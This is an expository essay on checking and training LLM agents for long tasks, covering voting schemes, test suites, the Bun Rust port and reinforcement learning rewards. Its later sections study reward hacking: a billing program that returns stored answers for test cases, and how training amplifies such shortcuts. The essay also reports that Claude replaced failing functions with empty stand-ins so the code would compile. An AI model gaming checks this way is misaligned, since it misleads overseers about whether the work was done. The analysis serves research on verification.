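When a segment is only one step long, a system can check it by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with many more.

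The MAKER system makes a new call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model outputs the next move and the resulting positions, which go into the next prompt. The prompt never includes the full record of earlier moves, so it stays short.

For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model is right with probability $p$ and, in the worst case, all its wrong answers are the same. The right answer then wins with probability

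$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At 99% accuracy, each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by about 99. With a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, which gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

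Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that made an error on roughly one move in a thousand, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. MAKER also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments). Long answers often signaled confused reasoning, and about 10% of those over roughly 700 tokens were wrong.

Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate because there were few of them, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Voting is most likely to fail on those moves. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

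MAKER had no outside check on whether a move was right. Voting worked because the model rarely got the same move wrong twice. When the researchers ran the model twice on a sample of 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the addition experiment by Sinha and colleagues, voting had helped only slightly, perhaps because all the answers at a given step were based on the same record of earlier mistakes.

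The researchers supplied the strategy, so the result is about carrying out a plan. They acknowledge that a short program could also generate the moves. They could also measure the model's error rate in advance by comparing its answers with the known solution, which is impossible for most practical work.

### Which tasks allow such splitting

MAKER's method suits tasks that someone can divide into steps beforehand, where a short description of the current state contains everything the next step needs. The model must be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, and the system must be able to detect when two answers are the same. Converting a million customer records from one format to another would fit these conditions well.

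Writing the billing program fits them badly, because a short description of the state may leave out an early decision that matters later. Two correct versions of a function also rarely match word for word, so they would count as different answers with one vote each. The expected cost of MAKER grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call, because long answers seldom agree exactly. The agent could run both versions on the same customers and compare the invoices, but then it would be checking its work by running code.

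Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important tasks are hard to split into smaller steps. In a preliminary experiment, they had models propose ways to break up the multiplication of large numbers and vote on the proposals. They call the results promising, but the steps of multiplication are already well known.

### Errors that more votes make worse

Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake most of the time. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time on some step and its wrong answers all agree. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. If the required lead is ten, it wins less than 2% of the time.

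In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping. The player starts with a row of $n$ red checkers and $n$ blue ones, separated by an empty cell, and has to swap the two colours. The solution takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, or 195 for 13 checkers of each colour, far fewer than the million moves of the Towers of Hanoi. The researchers again supplied the strategy and allowed no tools.

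The tested model, OpenAI's o4-mini, rarely made errors on any move in the Towers of Hanoi. In Checkers Jumping, it got most moves right almost every time but was wrong more than half the time on a few. When it was wrong, it had usually picked the right move but written down the new board incorrectly, for example by dropping one checker from a long row of red ones. A system that made one call per move failed beyond $n=11$ with this model.

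LEAD, the method Pushkin and Abbé propose, first prompts the model for the next move several times. If all the answers agree, it accepts that move. If they don't, it prompts the model for the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made and counts each remaining sequence's answer for the current move as a vote. It repeats this until one answer is three votes ahead.

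Starting from an earlier position helps because a move that is hard at the beginning of an answer can be easy in the middle. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move at $n=15$ right 50% of the time when its answer began with that move, 74% of the time when the answer began one move earlier, and every time when the answer began two moves earlier.

With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles at $n=13$. It solved none without the votes from the earlier position, and 28% without the lookahead. GPT-5.2 solved 80% at $n=17$, which takes 323 moves. But at $n=13$, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting and less than half a million for a single call per move.

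LEAD recovers from an error only if disagreement shows up before it commits to the move, because it can't take a move back. It also doesn't look ahead when the first answers all agree, even if they all make the same mistake, so the false-pass rate limits this method as well. With GPT-5.2 at $n=17$, such false agreement would have brought accuracy close to zero, so the researchers raised the number of first answers to 70.

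A one-line program that counted the checkers would have caught every board with one missing, however confident the model was that the board was correct. The researchers excluded tools to find out what the models could do unaided, but agents doing real work usually have them.

### Rereading work and running it

An agent can check its own work before handing it over, either by rereading it or by running it. Researchers call this self-verification. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models corrected their reasoning poorly without new information. One likely reason is that a model will overlook the same things when rereading as it did when writing.

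Reasoning models might do better because they often revise earlier steps as they work, but the evidence is thin and mostly discouraging. In the addition experiment, the Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved when told to recheck their totals.

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) tested a similar kind of review on programming competition problems. The model wrote and reviewed its program without running any code. In a separate call, without seeing the expected outputs, it predicted what the program would print for the sample inputs in the problem statement. It then saw its predictions beside the expected outputs and decided whether to submit the program or change it.

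Existing models did worse with this review than without it. Qwen3-32B solved 44.7% of one set of problems and 58.6% of a second when it simply answered, and the review lowered those scores by 10.6 and 20.1 percentage points. Scores for CWM, a coding model from Meta, fell by 4.8 and 7.4 points. The researchers read the attempts and found that the models mispredicted outputs and ignored the feedback.

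These results fit the 2023 finding, but neither experiment covers the strongest models of 2026. Both experiments also measure a review added after the answer, so they don't show how much checking a model already does while it reasons.

Running the program gives the agent information that rereading can't, because the output doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the code. The same experiments show that the programs often contain errors. In the first set, Qwen3-32B's programs passed the sample tests only 56.3% of the time, even though those tests were in the problem statement.

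### Writing, running and repairing

Suppose the billing agent writes a function that takes a customer's plan and leaving date and returns the month's charge. It runs the function on a sample customer, and the program stops with an error message identifying the line that subtracts a date from a piece of text. The agent converts the text to a date and runs the function again.

This time the function runs without crashing but returns €300 for a customer on a €30 plan. The amount is plainly too high, and the agent notices that it multiplied the price by the ten days used without dividing by the days in the month. It fixes the formula and gets €10.71.

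The agent then writes tests so that it doesn't have to inspect every result again. One test checks that a customer who stays all month pays €30, and another checks that the February customer pays €10.71. The agent reruns the tests after every later change, so if a change to the tax code at step 400 breaks the function from step 60, a test fails at once. Without the test, the agent might take another hundred steps that rely on the broken function.

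An error message also gives the agent more information than the pass-or-fail result used in the calculation with 50-step segments. It often includes the line where the program stopped, so the agent can repair that line and keep the rest of the segment. The calculation assumes that the agent discards and redoes the whole segment, so it underestimates coding agents in this respect.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, provide some evidence that agents that test their own work succeed more often. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 to rebuild features they had removed from existing programs, and tracked its progress on 200 separate tasks of the same kind. They used tests the agent never saw to judge whether each attempt passed.

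The researchers compared attempts at the same task from the same stage of training. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than attempts in which it didn't (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). Attempts in which the agent read more existing code before its first edit passed only 0.7 points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

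Easy tasks can't explain the result, because the comparison is between attempts at the same task. Still, the 4.2 points are an association, because the agent chose which attempts included checks. An agent that has understood the request may find it easier both to write the program and to think of tests for it, while an agent in trouble may run out of steps before it has anything to test. The bias could also go the other way if agents test more when their work is shaky. An experiment could settle this by preventing the agent from running its own checks in a random half of the attempts.

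The agent also checked its work in more ways as training went on. The average number of different checking commands it ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53. That count leaves out everything it ran before that edit, so it misses most of the cycle of running and repairing code.

### Predicting the output instead of running the program

Running code isn't always practical, because the program may be slow or depend on software that is hard to install. In one benchmark of machine learning projects, a run can take nine hours. Maimon and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could learn to predict the result well enough that the code wouldn't need to be run.

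Researchers first trained models on line-by-line written explanations of what real programs had done, then used reinforcement learning to reward each correctly predicted output. After this training, CWM predicted the output of its own programs with 80% accuracy on the first set of competition problems, up from 58% for the original release.

The researchers then repeated the cycle of writing, predicting and fixing, with up to ten versions of each program. They compared this cycle with one that used real runs instead of predictions, and with a version of CWM that they had trained only to solve such problems. The percentages below are for one final submission per problem.

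| Feedback on the program | First set (282 problems) | Second set (287 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Predicted outputs | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Real outputs | 65.3% | 63.8% |

Predicted outputs thus gave about half the improvement that real outputs gave. Even that may overstate the benefit of predicted outputs, because the model that received feedback had also had extra training in predicting outputs and repairing programs. Some of the gain in both rows could come from that training rather than the feedback.

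The review also broke some correct programs. On the first set, the final tests included many cases the model never saw. By those tests, the review repaired 10.4% of all programs and broke 5.0%. On the few sample tests the model could see, it repaired 17.0% and broke only 1.2%. Some changes evidently made programs pass the samples but fail other cases they had passed before.

A predicted output is still the model's own judgment, so it can contain the same mistake as the code. For example, rounding 2.675 to two decimal places in Python gives 2.67, because the computer stores a number slightly below 2.675. A model that overlooks this when writing the billing program will probably also predict €2.68 on the invoice, but running the program would show €2.67. Maimon and colleagues say the method's main weakness is difficult calculations, and they tested it only on programs that fit in a single file.

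Learning to predict execution may be useful even when the agent can run its code. In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict which line of a program runs next and how the variables change, and then trained it to write code. It averaged 57.1% on code-writing benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for a model trained only to write code. So some of what a model learns by predicting execution seems to carry over to writing code.

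### When the agent misreads the rule

An agent can run its program to see the actual output, but it still has to know what the correct output is. Suppose it misreads the rule about customers who leave mid-month and treats the leaving date as the first day without service. The February customer leaves at the end of the 10th and has used ten days, but the agent counts nine and writes a formula that charges €9.64.

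The agent then writes a test. To find the expected amount, it goes back to the specification, misreads it the same way and puts €9.64 in the test. The program returns €9.64, so the test passes. Ten more tests for other customers would also pass, because the agent would calculate every expected amount with the same wrong rule.

The agent's own tests catch errors in turning its understanding into code, such as forgetting to divide by the days in the month, but not errors in the understanding itself. If a tenth of the agent's wrong segments come from misreadings, its tests have a false-pass rate of at least 10%. In the calculation with ten segments, this limits the chance of a correct program to 53%, however many tests the agent writes.

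Catching the misreading requires getting the expected amount from another source. The company could supply old invoices its accountants have approved, or the agent could ask which day counts as the last.

### What an existing test suite added to the port of Bun

Few projects have as many such expected results as Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. In May 2026, its creator used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he is an interested party.

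Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once. It took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

Claude first translated all 1,448 files without running any code, while two other copies of Claude reviewed each translation. None of the new code worked at that point. The Rust compiler, which rejects code that breaks the language's rules, then reported about 16,000 errors, and the copies divided these among themselves. Once the program could start, they ran Bun's tests and worked through the failures. Within two days of the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

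Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked for both the Zig version and the Rust version. The software developer Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor in the rewrite. There were about 60,000 tests with more than a million comparisons, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any of them. Unlike the billing agent, which wrote its own tests, Claude therefore didn't have to decide what Bun should do in each case.

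The test suite could also catch problems that the compiler missed. When Sumner set the goal of getting the code to compile, Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner stopped this with an instruction to the reviewing copies. Even without that instruction, a test that needed one of the missing functions would have failed.

At least one test wrongly failed the Rust version of Bun. The test required Bun to reject a file nested 25,000 levels deep, to keep such files from crashing it. The Rust version used less memory and read the file without trouble, so it failed.

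The reviewers also helped, although they only read the code. Each was a separate copy of Claude that saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and was told to assume the code was wrong. One found code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same piece of memory twice. This suggests that rereading works better when the reader starts fresh, but Sumner doesn't report how many errors the reviewers missed or false alarms they raised.

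His account also doesn't show how the port would have gone without the test suite. Claude also had the complete Zig code to translate from, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading its output and changing its instructions when something went wrong. The rewrite seems to work in ordinary use. According to Sumner, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had been running on the unreleased new version since June, and hardly anyone had noticed. Willison found signs of that version in his own copy of Claude Code.

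The Rust version passed the entire test suite on all six platforms before Sumner merged it, but users and developers have since found 19 errors that the Zig version didn't have. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Claude copied a necessary update into a kind of check that Rust removes from finished programs, so the update ran in the developers' debugging version but not in the version for users.

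In another case, Claude wrote 64 as a temporary value and never replaced it. This lowered the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently no test did.

Since the merge, the team has also continuously fuzzed Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, by running them on automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing mainly detects crashes, so nobody has to write down the right output for each input. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing would not have found the billing agent's mistake, because charging €9.64 doesn't make a program crash.

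## Training on the results of execution

Developers can also train the model with rewards based on the results of running code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program checks each result without human judgment.

Training tries to raise the average reward over a collection of tasks:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; \tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,\tau)]$$

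Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is a task from the collection $D$, and $\tau$ is the trajectory the model $\pi_\theta$ produces on $x$. For the billing program, the reward $R$ might be 1 when all 200 sample invoices are right and 0 otherwise.

### One update, worked through

Nobody can calculate that average exactly, since there are far too many possible trajectories. Training instead samples $G$ attempts at the same task and uses them to estimate which change in the weights would raise the average:

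$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau_i)$$

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make trajectory $\tau_i$ more likely. The advantage $A_i$ determines how far they move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. Only text the model wrote counts towards $p_\theta(\tau_i)$, because the model didn't choose the error messages and other tool output.

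Most recent training of agents, as Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) note in *TEV*, uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which divides the difference between an attempt's reward and the group's average by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose again that two of eight attempts at the billing program pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failing one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one attempt passes, it gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each, so each success has more influence when successes are rare.

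### An agent trained on 72 tasks

Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained an agent this way in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*. They used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, including ones for email, payments and shopping. In a typical task, a user asks the agent to pay two friends for a trip. The agent has to find their text messages, work out that one of them wants a third of a $330 hotel bill, and send the money to the right person.

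The training set had only 24 scenarios with three variants each. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, made six attempts at each task, with up to 40 interactions per attempt. Its success rate on new tasks rose from 39.2% to 71.3%, compared with 61.9% for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model. On a harder set that included apps the model had never used in training, its success rate rose from 21.0% to 45.7%.

The reward depended only on the results, but it changed how the agent worked. The agent looked up documentation 4.7 times per attempt instead of 3.0, and it gave up after a failed call about a third as often. Training the model to copy the benchmark's own solutions worked much less well, with a success rate of 6.2%.

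Although the model trained on only 72 tasks, Chen and colleagues think it avoided memorizing them because its attempts stayed varied. When they ran the trained agent 100 times on one task, it succeeded 98 times, using 94 different sequences of calls.

Dividing by the standard deviation lowered performance from 71.3% to 61.9%. The standard deviation is small when nearly all attempts in a group have the same result, so dividing by it gives those groups more weight. For example, it raises the total influence of a group with one pass in eight attempts from 44% to 66% of that of a group with four passes. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learns more from tasks it solves some of the time.

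They also wanted to use each batch of attempts for several updates, which is risky because the model drifts away from the version that made the attempts. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits the drift by capping what training can gain from any change:

$$\min\left(\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}\,A,\;\; A + \epsilon|A|\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability under the version that made the attempt. If $A$ is 1.73 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising a probability beyond 1.2 times its old value gains nothing. Applying the cap to each token gave the 71.3%, while applying it to whole trajectories gave 53.3%. A trajectory's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so making each of 1,000 tokens just 0.1% more likely makes the trajectory 2.7 times as likely, and the cap then blocks the update.

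The conditions in this experiment were favourable. The model already solved about two in five tasks before training, so if all tasks had been equally hard, all six attempts at a task would have failed only 5% of the time. Failed attempts could also receive different rewards, because the reward was the fraction of a task's unit tests that passed.

### When every attempt fails

On a long task, a model may succeed so rarely that most groups of attempts contain no pass, and it learns nothing from those groups. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, a group of eight contains no pass with probability $(1-p)^8$.

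| Chance that an attempt passes | Groups of eight in which all fail | Attempts needed for an even chance of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 1 |
| 10% | 43% | 7 |
| 5% | 66% | 14 |
| 1% | 92% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 693 |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes the 500-step billing program about once in 150 attempts, so about 95% of its groups would be useless. Larger groups help, but they require many more steps. At a 1% success rate, an even chance of seeing at least one success takes 69 attempts of 500 steps each, or 34,500 steps.

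Developers often discard groups of attempts that all have the same result. That works when such groups are rare, but on long tasks they are most common at the start of training, when the model is weakest.

### One verdict for 500 steps

When an attempt passes, GRPO gives every step the same credit, including the mistakes. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that when only the outcome is judged, the learner observes what happened at each step but not whether the step was correct.

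The errors average out over many attempts, because good steps occur more often in attempts that pass, but this happens slowly. Suppose one early decision raises the billing agent's chance of passing from 20% to 30%, and the agent makes that decision in half of its attempts. It would take about 300 attempts for the difference to stand out from chance by two standard errors. An agent makes many such decisions in 500 steps, and training has to estimate all their effects from the same pass-or-fail results.

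More frequent verdicts would reduce both problems, since they would distinguish failed attempts by how much each got right and show roughly where each went wrong. People can rate individual steps, but that takes a lot of their time, so researchers have looked for ways to get such verdicts from a program.

### Progress scores from a known answer

Hu and colleagues build each task backwards from its solution. For a billing task, a program in their style would first generate a complete set of correct customer records and invoices, then damage the records in known ways, such as by duplicating some customers and deleting some dates. The agent sees only the damaged files and has to produce the correct ones.

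Because the program knows the correct state after every stage, it can score the agent's files at any time. The progress score $\Phi$ runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the agent destroys finished work. Credit for one part can't exceed the credit for the parts it depends on, so correct-looking totals earn nothing while the records beneath them are wrong. An attempt's reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi_{\text{end}}$$

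Two failed attempts that end with progress scores of 0.2 and 0.6 earn rewards of 0.05 and 0.15, so the update can shift the model toward the second. Training also credits each step only for progress from that step on, so a step that ruins finished work no longer gets the same credit as the steps that did the work.

In one group of eight attempts at a data-warehouse task, the ordinary reward was zero for all of them. Five ran out of context, two submitted an incomplete warehouse, and one built a complete warehouse but never submitted it. The progress score could distinguish between these attempts.

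The training set, TEV-GYM, has 1,170 tasks in seven fields. When a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on these tasks with pass-or-fail rewards, its average score on a benchmark of computing and mathematics tasks stayed at 0.25. Training with progress rewards raised the score to 0.29 and used about half as much computing time per step. The share of tasks that the model solved at least once in five attempts rose from 6% to 11%.

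That last gain probably means the model solved only two tasks instead of one, since the shares that Hu and colleagues report on this measure are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests a benchmark of about 18 tasks. The larger TEV-27B went from 17% to 28%, matching GPT-6 Astra when both got five attempts, but on the first attempt it solved 16%, against 28% for Astra. The reasons to expect progress rewards to help are much stronger than this evidence of how much they help.

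Rewarding progress also changes the goal somewhat. A pass earns more than a failure in any single attempt, but training raises the average reward across attempts. A cautious agent that always reaches a progress score of 0.9 but never finishes earns an average of 0.225. A bolder agent that passes 15% of the time and otherwise makes no progress earns about 0.19, so training would favor the cautious one.

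The method also needs tasks whose complete answer already exists. It suits repairing damaged billing records, but a company that wants a new billing program usually has no finished copy to work backwards from.

### Checkpoints from self-play

In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) had one model create tasks for another so that people do not have to write them. The first model (the proposer) explores an environment such as AppWorld, chooses a goal and carries it out, saving a copy of the environment after completing each meaningful subtask. It then describes the task in words, and the second model (the solver) gets only this description.

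The solver earns a reward of 1 if it leaves the environment in the same state as the proposer did. Otherwise, it earns the fraction of the saved checkpoints it reached. The proposer's reward includes a term that is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, which is also when groups with identical results are rarest.

Rewarding checkpoints can make a group of attempts useful for training even if every attempt fails. Suppose that 70% of failed attempts reach no checkpoint and 30% reach one. The chance that all eight failures in a group earn the same reward is then $0.7^8 + 0.3^8$, or about 6%, compared with 100% under pass-or-fail rewards.

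A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained through self-play, without any human-written training tasks, solved 59.7% of AppWorld's normal test tasks, up from 25.2%. Reinforcement learning on the human-written tasks alone gave 62.7%, and self-play followed by training on those tasks gave 69.2%.

Without subtasks, self-play reached only 45.8%, and the benefit of adding them was largest on the most complex tasks. However, the proposer also built different tasks when it earned a bonus for subtasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison measures both changes together, so it's unclear how much of the 14 points came from the finer rewards.

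Under their reward formula, an attempt also earns 1, the same as a success, if it reaches every checkpoint and then spoils the result, for instance by paying someone twice. The TEV reward avoids this problem by capping the reward for a failure at 0.25.

### A verdict for each stage

Some large projects have natural points for checking the work. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) used these points to build *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of 69 software projects with 5 to 15 stages each. In each stage, the agent has two to four hours to work on a request, starting from the code it wrote in earlier stages. In one project, the agent must write an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then upgrade it through four later versions of the language. The official test suite for each version helps to check the corresponding stage.

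Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passed 56.8% of the stages but completed the whole project in only 18.5% of its attempts. All 36 attempts by the nine models failed on 38 of the projects. For those projects, a reward based only on completion would have been zero every time, while a verdict on each stage could still have separated better attempts from worse ones.

Nobody has reported training on these tasks, so the benchmark shows only that the extra signal exists. Using it would take care, because an agent's result at one stage depends on its earlier work. Across all models, agents passed 70% of the stages that followed a pass but only 14% of those that followed a failure. Part of that difference must come from strong models and easy projects, which produce runs of passes. Still, an agent may write good code at stage six and fail because its code from stage two was broken, and a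 simple reward per stage would then penalize the good code.

The verifiers also take a lot of expert work to build. Expert engineers reviewed each task twice. Zeng and colleagues used existing specifications and test suites wherever they could, but a company's own billing rules, for example, rarely come with an official test suite.

### Scoring an attempt before it ends

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid waiting for the final result. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, they stopped each attempt after 40 steps and had a model judge how promising it looked. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software projects.

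The judge used a list of criteria for each task, such as whether the agent had reproduced the error before editing the code. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each list by comparing earlier attempts at that task that passed the tests with ones that failed.

The small model Qwen 3.5 9B solved 44.5% of new problems before training. Ordinary training on complete attempts and test results raised this to 49.7%, while training on the predictions raised it to 51.6% and used 52.7% fewer tokens. Training discarded 34% of groups with test results but 10% with predictions, because the judge could often rank attempts that would all have ended with the same result.

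When the researchers updated only the first 40 steps but kept the real test results as the reward, the model solved 49.8%, so updating only those steps doesn't explain the improvement.

The 1.9-point lead may not be reliable, however, because the reported confidence intervals cover chance in the evaluation but not differences between training runs, which can easily be that large. The token savings also don't account for running and testing the earlier attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol used to write its criteria. The method therefore still depends on real results, although training needs them less often.

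I am most surprised by how poor the predictions were. When two attempts had different test results, the judge ranked the better one higher only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Perhaps the judge rewarded good work that the tests missed, or the model learned more from many weak signals than from fewer strong ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Whether training needs step rewards

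Some older evidence also favours judging individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on judgments of individual steps were better at picking correct answers to mathematics problems than reward models trained on outcomes. However, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that outcome rewards are, in a certain sense, no harder to learn from than judgments of individual steps.

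In their setting, a learner has a fixed set of $N$ trajectories, each with $H$ steps. Every step has a true reward, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards. With process supervision, the learner receives the reward for each step, whereas with outcome rewards it receives only the sum.

The proof relies on recovering the hidden reward for each step from the sums. The learner considers a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions and picks the one whose sums best fit the observed totals. This can work because the same step occurs in many trajectories alongside different steps, just as you can work out the prices of groceries from enough receipts that list the items but give only the total.

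Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a new model $\pi$, and $J_{\hat{r}}(\pi)$ the average according to the recovered step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out a constant,

$$|J_{\hat{r}}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

The coverage assumption concerns $C$, the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the new model takes the action in that situation to how often the collected trajectories contain it there. If the new model takes an action in a situation where the trajectories never contain it, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

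Surprisingly, the collection has to cover only single steps, not whole trajectories. Suppose that each of 500 steps offers two options, the collection contains both equally often, and the new model always takes the first. The ratio of the new model's probability to the collection's is then 2 for each step but $2^{500}$ for the whole trajectory.

"No harder" here means no harder up to polynomial factors in the length of the task, which can be large. To keep the error bound constant, $N$ must grow with $H^3$, so a task ten times as long could need up to a thousand times as many trajectories. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that step verdicts reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of 6.7 for 20-step chains of reasoning and 21.7 for 100-step chains. Both figures are compatible with the theorem, but reductions of this size would matter a great deal to a developer who pays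 for the examples.

The coverage assumption is also harder to meet for language models than it first appears, because an agent's situation at step 400 includes the record of the previous 399 steps, and two attempts almost never share that record. If the whole record counts as the situation, covering the last step means covering the entire trajectory, and the earlier figure of $2^{500}$ applies again. The theorem is more useful if different attempts can reach the same situation, for example if only the current contents of the files matter.

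The theorem also doesn't help when all the attempts fail, because the collection then probably lacks some of the steps a successful model would take. It assumes a fixed collection, whereas most training lets the model make new attempts as it learns. For that case, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies problems that existing methods learn efficiently from step rewards but that are fundamentally harder to learn from outcomes.

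The theorem also differs from the remedies above because its step rewards are just the parts of the final reward. If only a finished billing program earns a reward, every step before the last has a reward of zero, and seeing those zeros wouldn't help. The progress scores in TEV help because they come from a hidden answer and contain information that the final verdict doesn't.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step rewards probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. That seems plausible for GRPO, which doesn't estimate the value of individual steps. But it isn't a reason for people who use GRPO today to avoid step rewards.

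They also prove that a developer can derive suitable step rewards from outcomes alone, by measuring how much each step changes the chance of success. If a step lowers the billing agent's chance of passing from 30% to 10%, its reward is −0.2. But estimating those chances requires completing the task many times from each point. Ten completions from each of 500 points would take 5,000 extra runs for a single trajectory.

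### Proof checkers as verifiers

Proof checkers such as Lean's kernel are the strictest verifiers used in training, because a flawed proof of the formal statement gets no reward.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on this signal. A model first translated mathematics problems into millions of formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement, and training reinforced the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. Even a wrong translation could be useful, because AlphaProof also learned from disproving false statements.

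Lean rejects an invalid step immediately, so AlphaProof didn't have to finish a proof attempt before an error was caught. But a valid step may not lead to a proof, and only a complete proof shows that the approach worked. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof therefore had few successes to learn from, as happens with other long tasks. To get more, it generated many variants of the problem and trained on those too, since it could prove some of them.

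At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. This took days of computing, and people had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

Much of the mathematics AI systems now produce still lacks such a check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI said the results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026).

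If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, a mathematician mainly needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. Otherwise, someone has to read the whole argument and judge whether it holds. A developer could reward a model as soon as Lean accepts its proof, but the reward for a manuscript without a Lean proof would depend on a reader's judgment.

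## When work passes the check but misses the intent

The billing program can pass its tests on all 200 sample customers and still be wrong, for two different reasons. The sample may not include anyone who switches plans mid-month, so nobody notices that the program overcharges those who do. Or the program may return stored totals for the 200 sample customers instead of calculating them.

In the first case, the agent did honest work and the tests missed a mistake. In the second, it earned the reward without doing the task, which is reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* counts both as false passes, but distinguishes those that come from gaps in the tests from those the agent causes. Adding a sample customer who switches plans to the tests would expose the honest mistake. It would do little about the second program if the agent can see the new test, because the agent can add that customer's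 total to its list.

### Why training favours shortcuts

Suppose the model takes a shortcut in 2% of its attempts at the billing task. The shortcut always passes, while honest attempts pass 30% of the time. Suppose also that in each round of training the model learns to imitate its passing attempts from the previous round. This is a simpler rule than GRPO, but it pushes in the same direction. The ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts then grows in every round by a factor of

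$$\frac{p_{\text{shortcut}}}{p_{\text{honest}}} = \frac{1}{0.3} \approx 3.3$$

After five rounds, the model takes the shortcut in 89% of its attempts. Its pass rate has climbed from 31% to 93%, while the share of attempts that pass honestly has dropped from 29% to 3%. A developer who watched only the pass rate would think training was going very well.

An honest mistake that the tests miss doesn't spread this way. If a program that mishandles plan switches passes as often as a correct one, training reinforces both equally and their ratio stays the same. The wrong program becomes more common only if it is easier to write, for example because the agent can skip a feature that no test covers.

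The factor is largest on long, hard tasks, where honest attempts rarely pass. At a success rate of 0.7%, as in the 500-step example, the factor is about 150. A shortcut that the model tries once in a thousand attempts would then make up 13% of attempts after one round and 96% after two.

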